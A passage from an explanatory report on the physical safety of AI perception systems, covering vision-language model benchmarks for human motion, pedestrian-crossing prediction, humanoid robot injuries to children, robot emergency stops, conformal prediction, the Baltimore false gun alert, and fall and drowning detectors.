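These results are hard to apply to bystanders. A camera on someone's head shows little of the wearer except their hands and forearms, whereas a car or robot usually has a view of the whole person from outside. The results are more relevant to smart glasses and to robots that learn tasks from first-person recordings.

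### Wrong directions and imagined movements

*NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on third-person views of computer-rendered figures that copy recorded human movements. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions, describe a movement in words and correct mistakes in a description. Across 1,307 items, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest, with 58.4 out of 100, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus with 54.9. GPT-5.4-mini scored 42.3.

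Nearly all of the models did worst on the direction of movement. On the multiple-choice test, the commercial models scored about 74 on questions about which body parts were moving and 51 on questions about which way the person went.

A car can tell which way someone is walking by comparing the person's successive positions, without a language model, so a language model's failure at this task does not necessarily make roads more dangerous. Questions about direction can also be ambiguous, since "left" may mean the figure's left or the viewer's.

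Bad questions are a wider problem in this field. When Cao and colleagues gave three experts 150 questions from an older benchmark, all three agreed with the official answer on only 34% of them. For their own benchmark, Cao and colleagues kept only questions that all three experts accepted. But Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the first drafts, which may have helped Qwen models.

The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Flash judge computer-generated movements and compared its choices with those of human raters. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with them was 0.70 for simple actions but 0.10 for the movements of particular body parts. Each figure comes from only 20 clips, but a company that used such a model to check its robot's understanding of people would have good reason to check the model's judgments too.

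The errors in a study of stroke patients are easier to connect with physical harm. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025) examined whether models could replace trained staff who count patients' arm movements and score their impairment from video. They tested 15 open models, from families including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, using recordings of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people.

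For the counting task, the researchers cut each video into pieces of about half a second and asked the models whether the hand was moving and whether it was holding something. Even the best models did only slightly better than a method that ignored the video and guessed from how often one kind of movement follows another. For the impairment task, the one model tested gave everyone nearly the same score, however severe their impairment.

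The errors included:

- **Wrong hand.** When one hand moved and the other was still, the model said that the still hand was moving more than 60% of the time. Cropping the image around the right hand or the left helped somewhat.
- **False grasp.** A hand hovering near an object could count as holding it, apparently because the two were close together in the flat image.
- **Imagined movement.** A severely impaired patient tried to raise an arm and barely moved it, and the model reported that the patient had completed the exercise.

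The researchers noticed the imagined movement in individual videos but did not measure how often it happened. This error would matter most in care, where a model that tends to describe attempted movements as completed could report that someone had got up after a fall when they were still on the floor. False grasps would matter when a robot hands someone a hot drink, because it must not let go until the person is holding the cup. A force sensor in the robot's hand could detect the person's pull directly, which seems safer than relying on a model's interpretation of the image.

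The models were better at broader questions. After the researchers reworded the instructions, one small model's accuracy at identifying which of nine activities a person was doing rose from 53.4% to 77.5%. Part of the change was to call a comb a "small rectangular object". It is encouraging for engineers that such a small edit helped so much, but a model this sensitive to wording may also behave differently after a change that seems harmless. With further adjustments, a system that combined a model with pose-tracking software counted some movements to within about 25% in two highly repetitive exercises.

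### Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

For a car, the most important of these judgements is whether someone near the kerb is about to step into the road. By the earlier estimate, a car at 25 mph must decide to brake about 1.1 seconds before impact, when a walking pedestrian is still outside the car's path.

A walking person's speed and direction are good evidence of where they will go next, if the software keeps and uses them, which Uber's did not in Tempe. Someone standing at the kerb has no useful speed or direction, so the software has to rely on weaker signs, such as which way they are facing, whether they are leaning forward, and whether the signal has just changed. Qin and Isik found that most vision models lack this kind of information about which way people are facing.

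Researchers usually study crossing intention with dashcam video. The software processes about half a second of a pedestrian's behaviour and predicts whether they will cross within the next second or two. Accuracy in such tests is easy to misread. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people at a kerb step out:

| Software | Crossings predicted | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts that people will wait | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
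| Predicts most crossings | 9 of 10 | 15 of 90 | 84% |

The second program has the lower accuracy and is far safer.

Intention also differs from action. Someone may want to cross but wait for the car, then go because it slows down. A recorded video cannot show how the person would have responded if the car had behaved differently.

Among the tests of general models, SOMA's questions about what a person will do next come closest to testing whether a model can anticipate pedestrians. The best model beat people on these questions by ten points, but that is weak evidence that models have this ability, because at least 30 of the 37 scored below the human average. The researchers had also removed every question that at least two of four language models could answer without the video. This would discard many predictable actions, yet most behaviour at a kerb is predictable, and a car can use that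 to anticipate what pedestrians will do.

No robotaxi company appears to publish how often its cars correctly predict whether pedestrians will cross, so the best evidence from real traffic is indirect. Waymo's rate of pedestrian injuries is 93% below its human benchmark, which would be hard to achieve if its cars were bad at anticipating people. But this doesn't show how much of the difference comes from prediction and how much from fast braking or lower speeds.

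A car can also make up for uncertain predictions by slowing early, as the Waymo in Dallas did. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of hitting someone justifies an emergency stop. If slowing down protects the person equally well and has a tenth of the downside, it is justified at a chance of about 0.1%. The car can then reasonably slow down even when someone is unlikely to cross, as long as it cannot rule out that they will.

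Companies could test such probabilities with data they already collect. Of the people the software gave a 10% chance of stepping into the road, about one in ten should have done so. A large fleet passes many thousands of people at kerbs every day, so companies could use this check to detect a bad software update long before it showed up in injury counts.

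## Humanoid robots in public places and homes

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot performing kung fu at a botanical garden in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but had no serious injuries. In March, another humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm while dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi province.

Both machines were probably G1s, made by the Chinese company Unitree. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, weighs 32 to 35 kilograms and costs nearly $14,000, according to Complex. Probably neither robot was using its sensors to detect people.

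### What controlled the robots

*Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) described the Urumqi show as a programmed sequence of movements. The boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Both accounts could be true, because an operator can start a stored routine from a handheld controller. The parents went to the police, according to *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (TVB News, 2026), but no findings appear to be public. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database lists the cause as not established.

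There is less evidence about the Shaanxi case. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, states that the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. That wording implies that the robot was checking for people, but nobody seems to have shown this, and a robot replaying a stored dance would also have continued.

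The best-documented case dates from 12 November 2025, when a kindergarten took its pupils to see a robot at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She needed three stitches and lost four baby teeth. Her mother, who watched the security video several times, told the Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 that the robot approached the children under an employee's control, took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised while her daughter stood still (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026).

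The museum said the operator, who worked for a contractor, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It also said the robot was still being rehearsed, not giving a scheduled show, which makes it harder to understand why a kindergarten class was standing around it. The family asked for the robot's logs, the operator's training records and an investigation report, but had received none of them by late August 2026. They settled a few days later. The contractor confirmed that the robot was a Unitree, and the museum was still running shows with one, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

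If the museum is right, a person made the perception error in Xiangyang. A G1 has the hardware to detect a child, a lidar and a depth camera, but it can perform a routine without using either. A robot that isn't using its sensors does not detect people, so it needs a barrier or software that checks for people before it moves.

Such a check would have to cover much more than the reach of the robot's leg. Suppose a robot takes two 30-centimetre steps and then kicks with a leg that reaches 70 centimetres, all in 1.5 seconds. The kick reaches 1.3 metres from the robot's starting point, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. The software would have to confirm that 3.7 metres were clear before the robot moved, unless the robot could stop mid-kick while standing on one leg.

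A fence is simpler, and none of these venues appears to have had one. A line on the floor would not be enough, because a robot can leave its route. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall did so in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026).

In the same article, an amusement-park manager, identified by a pseudonym, says anyone who can afford a robot can start putting on shows. His own park uses four trained operators, adds a safety attendant at each show, and clears people away before any large movement. But he says the industry has no common standard and such precautions depend entirely on each operator's goodwill. They also cost money in a fast-growing business. The article includes a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025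 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

### Why a humanoid is hard to stop

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory arm cuts its power, and the arm stays where it is. But a humanoid robot needs power to balance. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, explains that without power the robot collapses, possibly onto someone.

A rough calculation shows how dangerous that can be. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that topples from its feet. When the top of the rod has fallen to a height h, its speed is

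v = √(3g(L − h)),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a robot 1.3 metres tall, the head is moving at about 3.8 metres per second when it reaches the height of an 18-month-old child (0.8 metres), and at 6.2 metres per second when it hits the floor. A 35-kilogram robot releases about 220 joules in the fall, twice the energy of the delivery robot at walking pace in the earlier example. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about a second. A real robot's knees and hips would fold, which changes where it lands and how fast, but a toddler would still have little time to get out of the way.

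A robot can also hurt people after it has fallen. Earlier in 2026, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed on the ground and gave a man a bloody nose, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, another robot tripped and then threw kung fu kicks, NDTV reported. The software was probably still running the routine or making balance corrections that only work when standing. Makers could prevent much of this cheaply by cutting the power once a robot is lying down, which is safe because it can no longer fall. The tilt sensors it uses for balance can detect when it is down.

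Engineers can stop a robot that is still upright with a Category 1 stop, which keeps the power on while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. Agility Robotics, an American company, has added one to Digit, its humanoid that moves boxes in warehouses, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. On a humanoid, this stop works only if the robot finishes in a posture it can hold without power.

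Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens studied a robot that stops by returning to a neutral stance, upright with its arms at its sides, after which staff can attach a harness and switch it off. That movement can be dangerous if people are standing close, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. The researchers ran simulations to find the situations from which the robot could stop safely. They concentrated on rare, critical ones, because random simulations would mostly have repeated easy cases. They used the results to build PRISM, a monitor that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely.

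Siemens demonstrated PRISM on a commercial robot a little over four feet (1.2 metres) tall. The university's account includes no error rates. A monitor built from simulations may also miss hazards that nobody simulated, such as a child hugging the robot's leg. Still, PRISM addresses the right problem, because an operator who waits until something goes wrong may find that every way of stopping is dangerous. A warning gives the operator time to move the robot away from people first.

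Wheels remove most of the danger of a robot falling, but robots on wheels can still hurt people. In July 2016, a wheeled security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall, according to the AI Incident Database.

### How hard a humanoid can hit

Nobody appears to have published measurements of a G1's kick. Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that the robot's joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque. If the foot and lower leg behave like a 3-kilogram mass moving at 4 metres per second, then by the formula for factory robot arms, a kick to the abdomen would peak at about 670 newtons, three times the limit for a brief impact on an adult worker. The limit for the face is much lower, and a G1 can kick about as high as a five-year-old's face.

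Slow movements can be dangerous too, because the force is greater close to a joint. A torque of 100 newton metres produces about 170 newtons at the end of a 60-centimetre leg, but about 3,300 newtons at a point 3 centimetres from the axis. That is roughly the weight of a 340-kilogram object and could crush a finger caught behind a robot's knee. Adults rarely put their hands there, but toddlers and pets are at knee height most of the time.

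Small pets are hard for a humanoid robot to see from above. If its camera is 1.6 metres off the floor and can see no lower than 45 degrees below the horizontal, a cat 30 centimetres tall disappears from view within 1.3 metres of the camera. The robot has to store the cat's last position, tilt its head or carry another sensor lower down.

In a November 2025 lawsuit, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure, alleged that one of its robots had hit with 20 times the force at which people feel pain during impact tests, and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The allegation is plausible for a strong, fast robot, but without the test data it is impossible to tell how the robot was moving or whether its software would allow that movement near a person.

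Manufacturers also promote humanoid robots for their strength. Unitree introduced a larger model, the H2-X, in October 2026 with a video of it kicking in a car door. At a kung fu demonstration the next day, the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree intends the H2-X for security and rescue work, where it could meet people who are injured or lying on the ground.

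### A robot that kneels when people approach

Agility unveiled its humanoid robot Digit 5 in September 2026. The robot's sensors continuously check for people, and when they detect someone, it moves out of the way, stands still or lowers itself to the ground, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). The company's video shows it dropping to its knees as someone comes round a corner.

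The robot kneels for a practical reason, although the headline describes the posture as fear. A kneeling robot has less distance to fall and can probably stay in place without power, so Agility can use the kind of stop that works for a factory arm.

If kneeling takes two seconds, however, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before the robot has finished, so the robot has to detect them from farther away than that. This is often impossible at a blind corner. Someone who appears 2 metres away could reach the robot while it was still kneeling down, so freezing might be safer. Agility could reduce the problem by having the robot slow down near corners or keep its distance from them.

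Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the robot's response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". This should let it get more done in a busy warehouse than if it knelt whenever anyone was visible. But it also means that a wrong estimate can trigger the wrong response, as it did after the Cruise collision in San Francisco. Agility does not appear to have published how often Digit 5 misses people or misjudges what they are doing. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*.

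### Robots in the home

Velagapudi pointed out in The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (2025) that a dishwasher is also a robot, and one already proven safe in the home. A dishwasher works behind a door and stops when someone opens it, whereas a humanoid has to work in the same space as the family.

The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, from the company 1X. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and relies mainly on cameras. Figure also designed its Figure 03 robot with homes in mind. Both companies emphasise soft coverings, and 1X moves NEO's joints with tendons, which it says makes them gentler than the stiff gears in most robots. These measures make a collision less harmful but do much less to protect someone from the robot's weight if it falls on them.

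Remote operators still do part of the work. When 1X launched NEO, it said that an employee could take control for chores the robot had not learned, at times the owner had approved. In demonstrations to journalists that autumn, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot.

A remote operator may interpret a scene better than the software, and would probably realise that a lump under a blanket could be a child, or that a toddler with outstretched arms was about to grab the robot. But an operator is too slow to be the last safeguard. If video and commands take 0.3 seconds to travel and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it begins to stop. The operator also sees only what the cameras show, so a cat at the robot's feet may be hidden from both the operator and the software. The robot therefore needs to detect contact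 and limit its force automatically, even when an operator is controlling it.

Nobody seems to have published how often humanoids injure people in homes, how many hours the robots work there, or how many of those hours involve remote control. Without these figures, a small number of reported accidents is not evidence that the robots are safe.

### How a robot can act on its own uncertainty

A robot can be safer without better perception if it can detect when its perception is unreliable. Suppose its software gives a lump on the living-room floor a 70% probability of being a cushion, 18% a child, 9% a dog and 3% an adult. A robot that acts on the most likely answer will treat the lump as a cushion and perhaps try to pick it up.

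Acting on the 18% would be better only if that figure is accurate, and this kind of software is often overconfident. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by turning the software's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the engineers choose, however inaccurate its confidence estimates are.

The engineers first collect n scenes that the software has not trained on and have people label them correctly. These scenes are the calibration data. For each one, the engineers calculate an error score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the software gave to the correct answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they can accept a failure rate of α, they take the score in position

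k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

and call it q. In a new scene, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration scenes and a failure rate of 5%, k is 95. If the 95th score is 0.88, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 12%. For the lump on the floor, the set contains "cushion" and "child". The robot should choose an action that is safe in either case, such as keeping away or asking someone.

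The guarantee holds if the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, because its error score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the correct answer.

In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind used this method to decide when a robot should ask for help. If someone told the robot to put a bowl in the microwave and there were two bowls on the counter, the set could contain two possible actions, and the robot would ask which bowl the person meant. A toddler cannot answer such a question, so the robot needs a safe default near small children.

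The weak point is the assumption that a new scene comes from the same source. Suppose that 90% of the people in the calibration scenes were standing adults and 10% were crawling children, and that the set contained the right answer for 99% of the adults but only 59% of the children. The average is 95%, as promised. Here is what happens in homes with a different mix:

| Crawling children as a share of the people the robot meets | Sets that contain the right answer |
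|---|---|
| 10% (as in the calibration data) | 95% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 67% |

The software is the same in every row. A family with a baby gets the least protection, although its need is greatest.

Engineers can fix this problem by calculating a separate q for each category, so that the set includes "child" for at least 95% of children, however many there are in the home. The 95% figure still holds only if the children look like those in the calibration data. A child in a dinosaur costume, or in a room darker than any the engineers photographed, may get a much lower score. The robot could collect new calibration data in each home, but someone would have to label it, and the family might not want its pictures to leave the house.

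A failure rate of 5% is also far too high for anything that can hurt a child. A robot that meets a child 20 times a day would leave "child" out of the set about once a day. A rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration scenes with children. With fewer, the set must always include "child" to satisfy the guarantee, so the robot would have to treat every cushion as a possible child. The method also does not help when the software fails to detect a child at all, because it builds sets only for things the software has detected.

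Conformal prediction is therefore more useful for deciding when to slow down or ask than for proving that a robot is safe.

### Standards for walking and personal-care robots

The main standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, which ISO published in 2014 for personal-care robots. It covers machines that fetch things, help people move, or carry people, and it treats pets as something to protect. But it has few numerical limits, and its introduction leaves fuller data on children, older people and pregnant women to possible future editions. ISO has been working on a revision that also covers other service robots.

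Robots that have to balance need additional rules. When Agility added an emergency stop to an earlier version of Digit, no safety standard existed for such robots, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. ISO has since begun work on one, ISO 25785-1, which Agility helped propose. The standard will have to define a safe stop for a machine that falls over without power. ISO does not appear to have published it yet.

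The new standard is for industrial robots, so it would not cover the kung fu show in Urumqi or a humanoid in a kitchen. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, suits the kitchen humanoid better, but it was written before anyone sold humanoids for homes. A robot that performs for a crowd is hard to describe as a personal care robot, so the robots that have hurt children in public are largely outside both standards.

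Research has a similar gap. Sárosi found that most of the 121 studies in the 2025 review focused on physical safety, while fewer covered standards or cybersecurity. Sárosi also found that the adoption of safety standards in research lagged behind the technology. The review maps what researchers have studied but does not measure which safeguards prevent injuries.

The shortage of work on cybersecurity matters because a robot can be dangerous even when its sensors and joints work. At a university sports event in Xi'an in April 2026, a dancing humanoid unexpectedly grabbed a student in a hug, though she was not hurt. The reported cause was interference from drone signals, according to the OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026). If that is correct, a robot that depends on a radio link should be able to go into a safe posture without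 the operator's help, and should do so as soon as the link becomes unreliable.

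## AI cameras that watch people: a false gun alarm and missed falls

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after AI software flagged his bag of crisps as a possible gun. The officers put him in danger by arriving with guns drawn, 17 minutes after safety staff had cancelled the alert.

Cameras that watch for falls or drowning can cause harm in the opposite way, by missing someone who needs help.

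### How a cancelled alert still brought police

Allen and three friends were waiting for a lift home after football practice. Their school uses Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert, to search footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to the students' lawsuit, the software estimated a 90% probability of a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it.

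The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
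| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the school system's procedure, the central safety office decides whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts only for their information. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal, Kate Smith, got it as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's inspector general for education later found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. Smith noticed that message only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

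The students' lawyers allege that she sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, which the officer forwarded to county police (Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*). The screenshot would not have shown that the alert had been cancelled. The police department's own facilitator had helped to cancel it, but that information did not reach the officers who went to the school.

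According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars and eight officers came. The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. One officer then said, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". A frightened teenager could easily have run or reached into a pocket.

Police body-camera video shows officers arriving with guns drawn and handcuffing Allen, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. In the video, several officers later look at the alert image and conclude that it looks more like a bag. Having just searched him gave them an advantage, but the safety staff had reached the same conclusion from the image in about two minutes.

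### What the vendor, the schools and the inspector general said

Omnilert expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done what it was supposed to do. Their description is fair for the first two minutes, except that the vendor's reviewers let the alert through. It leaves out the purpose of the review, which was to keep armed police from responding to false alarms.

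The inspector general reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something near his hip or pocket, and not to the bag alone. This fits Griffin's (2025) early account in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that Allen put the empty bag in his pocket. A company spokesperson blamed the way light fell on the bag, which could also have contributed.

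School officials told investigators that they had trained principals in person before turning the system on, but provided no attendance records. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, and training staff and police twice a year. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that month.

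The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and does not consider race. This reasoning is weak because software can raise more false alarms for one group without using race as an input. For example, it might be worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand than from a light one. Checking for bias in the software would require false-alarm rates for each group, which nobody appears to have published. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have called police about white students, which testing the software cannot answer.

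The four students, who are all Black, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such software until adequate procedures exist for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Guns are so rare in front of school cameras that even an accurate detector will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one camera view in 10 million contains a real gun. The software detects 95% of real guns and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 other views. Over 10 million views, it raises about 100 false alarms and 0.95 real ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

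P = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f) = 0.94%,

where r is the share of views with a gun, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

An alarm from this detector is still strong evidence of a gun, because it multiplies the odds by d/f, or 95,000. But the odds start at 1 in 10 million, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 in 105. Software with a tenth as many false alarms would still produce about ten false alarms for every real one.

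Adding a human reviewer helps much more. Suppose that the reviewer rejects 96% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones. Over a billion views, 100 of which contain a gun:

| Stage | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 90 | 400 | 18% |

The 96% is close to a measured figure. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to Baltimore County's schools over two years required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call. Staff received thousands of alerts, so the software probably flagged at least 50,000 objects, or about 70 a day.

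In the lawsuit, the second figure is presented as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews notes that this goes too far, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Education Week (2025) reports that in another district, a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle set off alerts. Software that flags a replica rifle has recognised the shape correctly, but a person has to judge from the context whether it is a threat.

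Still, a 90% score should not have convinced anyone that the gun was real. If Omnilert often forwards alerts with scores that high, the score greatly overstates the chance that police are needed.

Guns are also rare in the images processed by ZeroEyes, a competitor. The company has confirmed more than 1,000 guns since 2023, according to *ZeroEyes marks successful 2025 highlighted by rapid growth, expanded partnerships* (2026). ZeroEyes' *Guns in Plain Sight Education* (2025) reports that it processes about 124,000 images a day. If that average held for three years, there was roughly one confirmed gun for every 135,000 images. These images must already be a selection, because they come from thousands of buildings and a single camera sampled once a second produces 86,400 images a day. A person reviewing them would very rarely see a gun, though not every image without a confirmed gun was a false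 alarm.

A 1% chance that there is a gun in a school easily justifies two minutes of someone's attention, but it is a poor reason to point guns at four teenagers, because that could also kill someone.

### When reviewers agree with the software

The table assumes that the reviewer judges each image independently. In practice, an image that fools the software may also fool a person, especially one who knows that the software has flagged a gun. At Brazoswood High School in Texas, ZeroEyes' software flagged shadows from a ditch and a shrub, and a human reviewer agreed that they could be a threat. The school went into lockdown while parents were dropping off their children, according to the newsletter article *Can AI Stop School Shootings?*

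Reviewers can also miss real guns because they see so few. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. It may therefore be optimistic to assume that a reviewer would report 95% of real guns.

Experience probably explains some of the difference between the safety office and the principal at Kenwood. The office handles alerts from 165 schools, several a day on average, while a principal may see one every few weeks. If alerts are sent to more people, most of the added recipients will have little practice in checking them.

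### Guns the cameras do not detect

In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert's software. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the first shots. The student also accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the software. No court has ruled on these claims.

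A camera cannot detect a gun inside a bag or under a coat. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the school had no traditional metal detectors, which critics believe would probably have caught the weapon. But metal detectors require staff and cause queues at every entrance.

These systems do sometimes find real weapons. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's system identified six firearms. But that count does not show how many guns the software missed, and no independent measurement of missed guns appears to be public.

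### Falls that nobody notices

Falls in care homes and hospitals are more common than gun incidents, and false alarms about them are less frightening, but an undetected fall can be very dangerous. In 2008 Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne reported a year-long study of 110 people over 90 in Cambridge, England. Sixty-six fell, and 20 of those lay on the floor for an hour or more. Most had a call alarm within reach or on their body but did not use it. A detector that works without the person pressing anything could help them a great deal.

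Most published fall detectors perform very well in tests with acted falls. In 2012, Fabio Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls by patients at high risk of falling. On average, the methods detected 57% of the falls, and the best detected 83%. In one day's recordings from three patients, the methods raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

Those methods used motion sensors worn on the body, not cameras, and today's software is much better. The study is still useful because it shows how much performance can drop when the falls are real. Good evidence for cameras is scarcer. In a study published in 2015, Erik Stone and Marjorie Skubic tested a depth camera in the apartments of 13 older people. Their combined nine years of recordings contained nine natural falls, and stunt actors performed the other 445 falls in the data.

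Actors usually know when they are going to fall, and they drop quickly onto a mat in clear view of the camera. Older people often slide off a chair, grab at furniture or sink slowly against a wall. A detector trained to recognize sudden drops may miss these slower falls. Stephen Robinovitch and colleagues (2013) studied video of 227 real falls in long-term care and found that only 21% began with a trip or stumble. The most common cause, at 41%, was shifting weight incorrectly, for example while standing up or turning.

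Real rooms are also harder for cameras. When Glen Debard and colleagues recorded four older people at home for several months, they found poor image quality, furniture that had been moved and walking frames that partly hid the person. A bed can completely hide someone lying behind it. Tests with acted falls also tend to leave out most everyday movements, such as kneeling to pick up a slipper or dropping heavily into an armchair, so they reveal little about false alarms.

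The base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose a care home has 50 residents who each fall an average of 1.5 times a year, and its detector catches 83% of falls but raises one false alarm per resident per day. The staff will get 50 false alarms a day, or about 290 for every fall detected. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm per resident about every ten months, a rate too low to verify in a test lasting an afternoon.

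### Drowning detection

A pool camera must raise an alarm much sooner than a fall detector, because a person without oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes. Most systems look for a body lying still on or near the bottom, so they cannot raise an alarm until the swimmer has sunk. Glare, splashing and other people in the pool can hide the swimmer from the camera.

Lifeguards also miss people. In 2001 the consultancy Jeff Ellis & Associates put dummies underwater at about 90 American pools and found that lifeguards took an average of 1 minute 14 seconds to notice them. A detector can therefore help. At a pool in Bangor, Wales, in 2005, a camera system alerted lifeguards to a 10-year-old girl on the bottom, and they rescued her. But one rescue does not show how often such a system misses someone. Drownings in guarded pools are too rare to measure this at a single pool, and tests with dummies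 are easier than real cases because a dummy lying still is easier to detect than a child among moving swimmers.

### How false alarms and reliance weaken human watching

People who answer dozens of alarms and find nothing wrong tend to answer the next one more slowly. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 99% of the monitor alarms on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to a new one. Nurses may have been busier at those times, so those alarms may not explain the whole delay.

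False alarms sometimes lead people to stop using a system. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a weapons detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The detector used Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras, but it raised the same kind of false alarm.

A monitor with few false alarms creates a different risk, because staff may trust it and check on people less often. Suppose care-home staff check every room every 30 minutes, so a person who falls waits 15 minutes on average. The home then installs a detector that catches 80% of falls immediately, and reduces the checks to one every four hours. Most people who fall now get help sooner, but those whose falls the detector misses wait two hours on average, which raises the average across all falls from 15 minutes to 24. The detector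 would have to catch at least 87.5% of falls to keep the average from rising, and even then the longest wait would be four hours instead of 30 minutes.

Keeping the old checks avoids this problem but removes much of the financial reason for buying the detector. Before reducing the checks, a home should measure how many real falls the detector misses in its own rooms by comparing the alerts with the falls that staff find.

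### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

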